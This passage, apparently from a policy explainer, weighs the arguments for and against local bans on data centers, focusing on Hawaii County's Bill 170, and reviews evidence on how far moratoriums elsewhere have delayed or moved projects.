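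A single data center in Hawaii would be unlikely to create a tech industry around it like Arizona's. The Arizona Technology Council, a trade group, calls data centers a big driver of that state's $35 billion tech industry, but Arizona has more than 180 of them.

#### Useful smaller facilities

A broad ban can block data centers that a community needs. Seattle adopted an emergency moratorium on data centers. The Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* notes that smaller shared centers in the city process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research. If a city or county stops all data centers because of fears about AI, those services could become more expensive or less reliable.

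For the Big Island, this is the best argument against the July draft of Bill 170, because the draft's vague definition could discourage the small local projects the island is most likely to get. A numerical threshold would address most of this objection while keeping the ban on large centers.

#### Moving the problem elsewhere

If one place bans data centers, developers may go to a neighbor with weaker rules. The neighbor may then adopt its own ban, and projects may end up wherever residents have the least political power. Rawlins-Fernandez raised a related concern, arguing that mainland projects target communities "less able to fight off these projects."

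The objection is stronger for Superior than for Hawaii County. A data center in Hermantown could affect people across the state line in Superior, but one on Oahu wouldn't use the Big Island's water or electricity. If a ban sent a project from the Big Island to the mainland, everyone would probably be better off, because the project would get cheaper power from a grid that could handle it more easily and burns far less oil.

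#### Strict conditions instead

The main alternative to a ban is to allow data centers under strict rules. Phoenix's mayor joined about 40 other cities around the world in a pact that encourages keeping data centers away from homes, preventing pollution and powering them without fossil fuels. Arizona's largest utility has asked regulators to raise rates for its large users by 45 percent, compared with 14 percent overall. Conditions like these could let a community keep some of the benefits and make the developer pay for the damage.

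Some people who want a pause also want this outcome. Frank Davis, a retired surgeon who advises Bulloch County on groundwater, supported extending the moratorium so the county could study the subject. He thought that good rules could bring in tax revenue and "still not destroy the environment."

Brookings argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data, improve transparency and bring lawmakers, companies and residents together. *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) lists what officials should ask and whom they should involve before construction starts. Maui has two years for that work. Bill 170 includes no comparable study period, although the council could use the state working group's report when it is published.

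Supporters of a ban can reply that conditions work only as well as the government enforces them. Hawaii County can't set electric rates, and it has no experience supervising a 50 MW data center. A developer would also have far more lawyers and engineers working on the conditions than the county. With a ban, the county wouldn't have to negotiate or enforce conditions, and a later council could repeal the ban if a developer brought a convincing plan.

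That reply is persuasive for hyperscale centers, since even a well-run 100 MW center would overwhelm the island's present grid. But a county could control the effects of small centers with ordinary limits on power, water and noise, so the reply is much less persuasive for them.

### Whether bans have stopped or moved projects

So far, local moratoriums have delayed very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked planned projects in places with moratoriums and found that about 2.3 gigawatts (GW, each equal to 1,000 MW) out of 21 GW were likely to face delays. The delays affected three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online nationwide in 2027.

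Most of the moratoriums missed "the site, the permit, or the timeline." A town's pause doesn't stop a project that is outside its borders, already has its permit, or won't need one until the pause is over. A ban passed before a project gets its permit has a much better chance of working, which is an argument for acting early.

McGuireWoods reports that local bans and restrictions have blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Both findings could be true, because a gigawatt of AI computing can cost tens of billions of dollars, so a few very large projects could account for the whole amount.

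Neither figure is much help in judging early bans in places like Boise or Maui. The SemiAnalysis audit covered planned projects, so it would miss a developer who looked elsewhere because of a ban in a place with no planned project. Developers rarely announce the sites they ruled out, so the deterrent effect could be substantial or close to zero.

Local bans may matter more for projects that have yet to start. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimated that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 across the 20 leading states. They had not started on most of the 62 GW expected in 2028. The paper described a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest single risk to the US buildout, which suggests that one large state can have more effect than hundreds of towns.
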